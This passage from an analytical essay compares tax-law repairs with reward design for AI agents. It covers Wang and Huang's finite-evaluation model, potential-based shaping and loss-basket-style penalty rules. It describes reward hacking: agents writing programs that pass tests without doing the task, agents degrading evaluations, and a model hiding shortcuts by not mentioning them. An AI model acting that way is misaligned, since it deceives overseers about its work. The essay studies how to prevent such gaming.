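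The fifth axiom depends on how many tools interact. If each tool interacts with only ten others, 1,000 tools create 6,000 dimensions, and five checks per tool cover 83 percent of them. That coverage stays the same as the developer adds tools. Assuming that a fixed share of all possible pairs interact may be realistic for a dozen tools but much less so for thousands that rarely appear in the same task.

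Counting dimensions also doesn't measure their importance. If the unchecked combinations account for 1 percent of the value of the work, coverage by count can approach zero while the possible loss from neglecting them stays small. Wang and Huang claim that distortion grows as coverage falls, but the result they cite shows only that some distortion exists at any level of coverage. They propose testing the same model with larger and larger sets of tools to see whether unmeasured quality falls, but they do not run the test.

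The model also fits neglect better than fabrication. An agent that writes a program to pass a test without doing the task does more than put too little effort into an unmeasured part of the job. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself, but they give only a partial argument and leave the problem open.

### Which repairs carry over

None of these works asks whether a repair in one field would help in the other, so the following judgments are inferences.

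Settling accounts at the end is the tax repair that transfers best to reward design. Potential-based shaping already does this for progress bonuses, as an accrual tax with a charge at death does for gains. Auerbach's interest charge also has a simple counterpart, which is to raise a late penalty enough to offset discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives 200 steps late counts in full if the designer raises it to 746. The designer must know how long ago the agent took the harmful action, much as the tax office must know how long the owner held the asset. Raising the penalty does not address harm that appears after training ends.

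The most effective parts of the 1986 reform brought the tax on similar kinds of income closer together. A reward designer can do the same by scoring a behaviour the same way whatever form it takes, but first has to recognize the behaviour in each form. In Google's accidental experiment, that would have meant penalizing a shortcut whether or not the model mentioned it, which requires a detector that doesn't depend on the model's words.

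The equivalent of a loss basket in reward design is a rule that points earned in one category cannot offset penalties in another. A coding agent could then not make up for running a dangerous command by finishing more tasks. As in tax law, the rule also forbids trades that the designer would have welcomed, and it encourages the agent to move a penalty into a category where it has points to spare.

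Reward repair fixes one known exploit at a time, much as courts and tax authorities deal with tax shelters. Unlike them, a trainer can rerun the agent immediately and look for the next exploit before anyone relies on the system. The finite-evaluation argument applies to tax law only where the law itself creates the categories. Ten asset classes with different rules form 45 pairs whose differences someone could exploit, and treating all ten alike removes those differences. But a designer cannot remove the interactions between an agent's tools by rewriting the reward.

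Tax reformers can usually define the base they want. Haig-Simons income and a cash-flow tax can each be defined in one line. People dispute the exact boundaries of both definitions, but for most investments the hard parts are valuing the assets, finding the cash to pay the tax and winning votes. The Dutch government had a complete bill for yearly taxation and abandoned most of it before it took effect.

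A reward designer can change the measure between training runs without a parliament's approval, but usually can't say what the right measure would be. The exceptions are tasks such as chess, where the rules define a win, so the designer can train on the true reward and may need shaping only to speed up learning.
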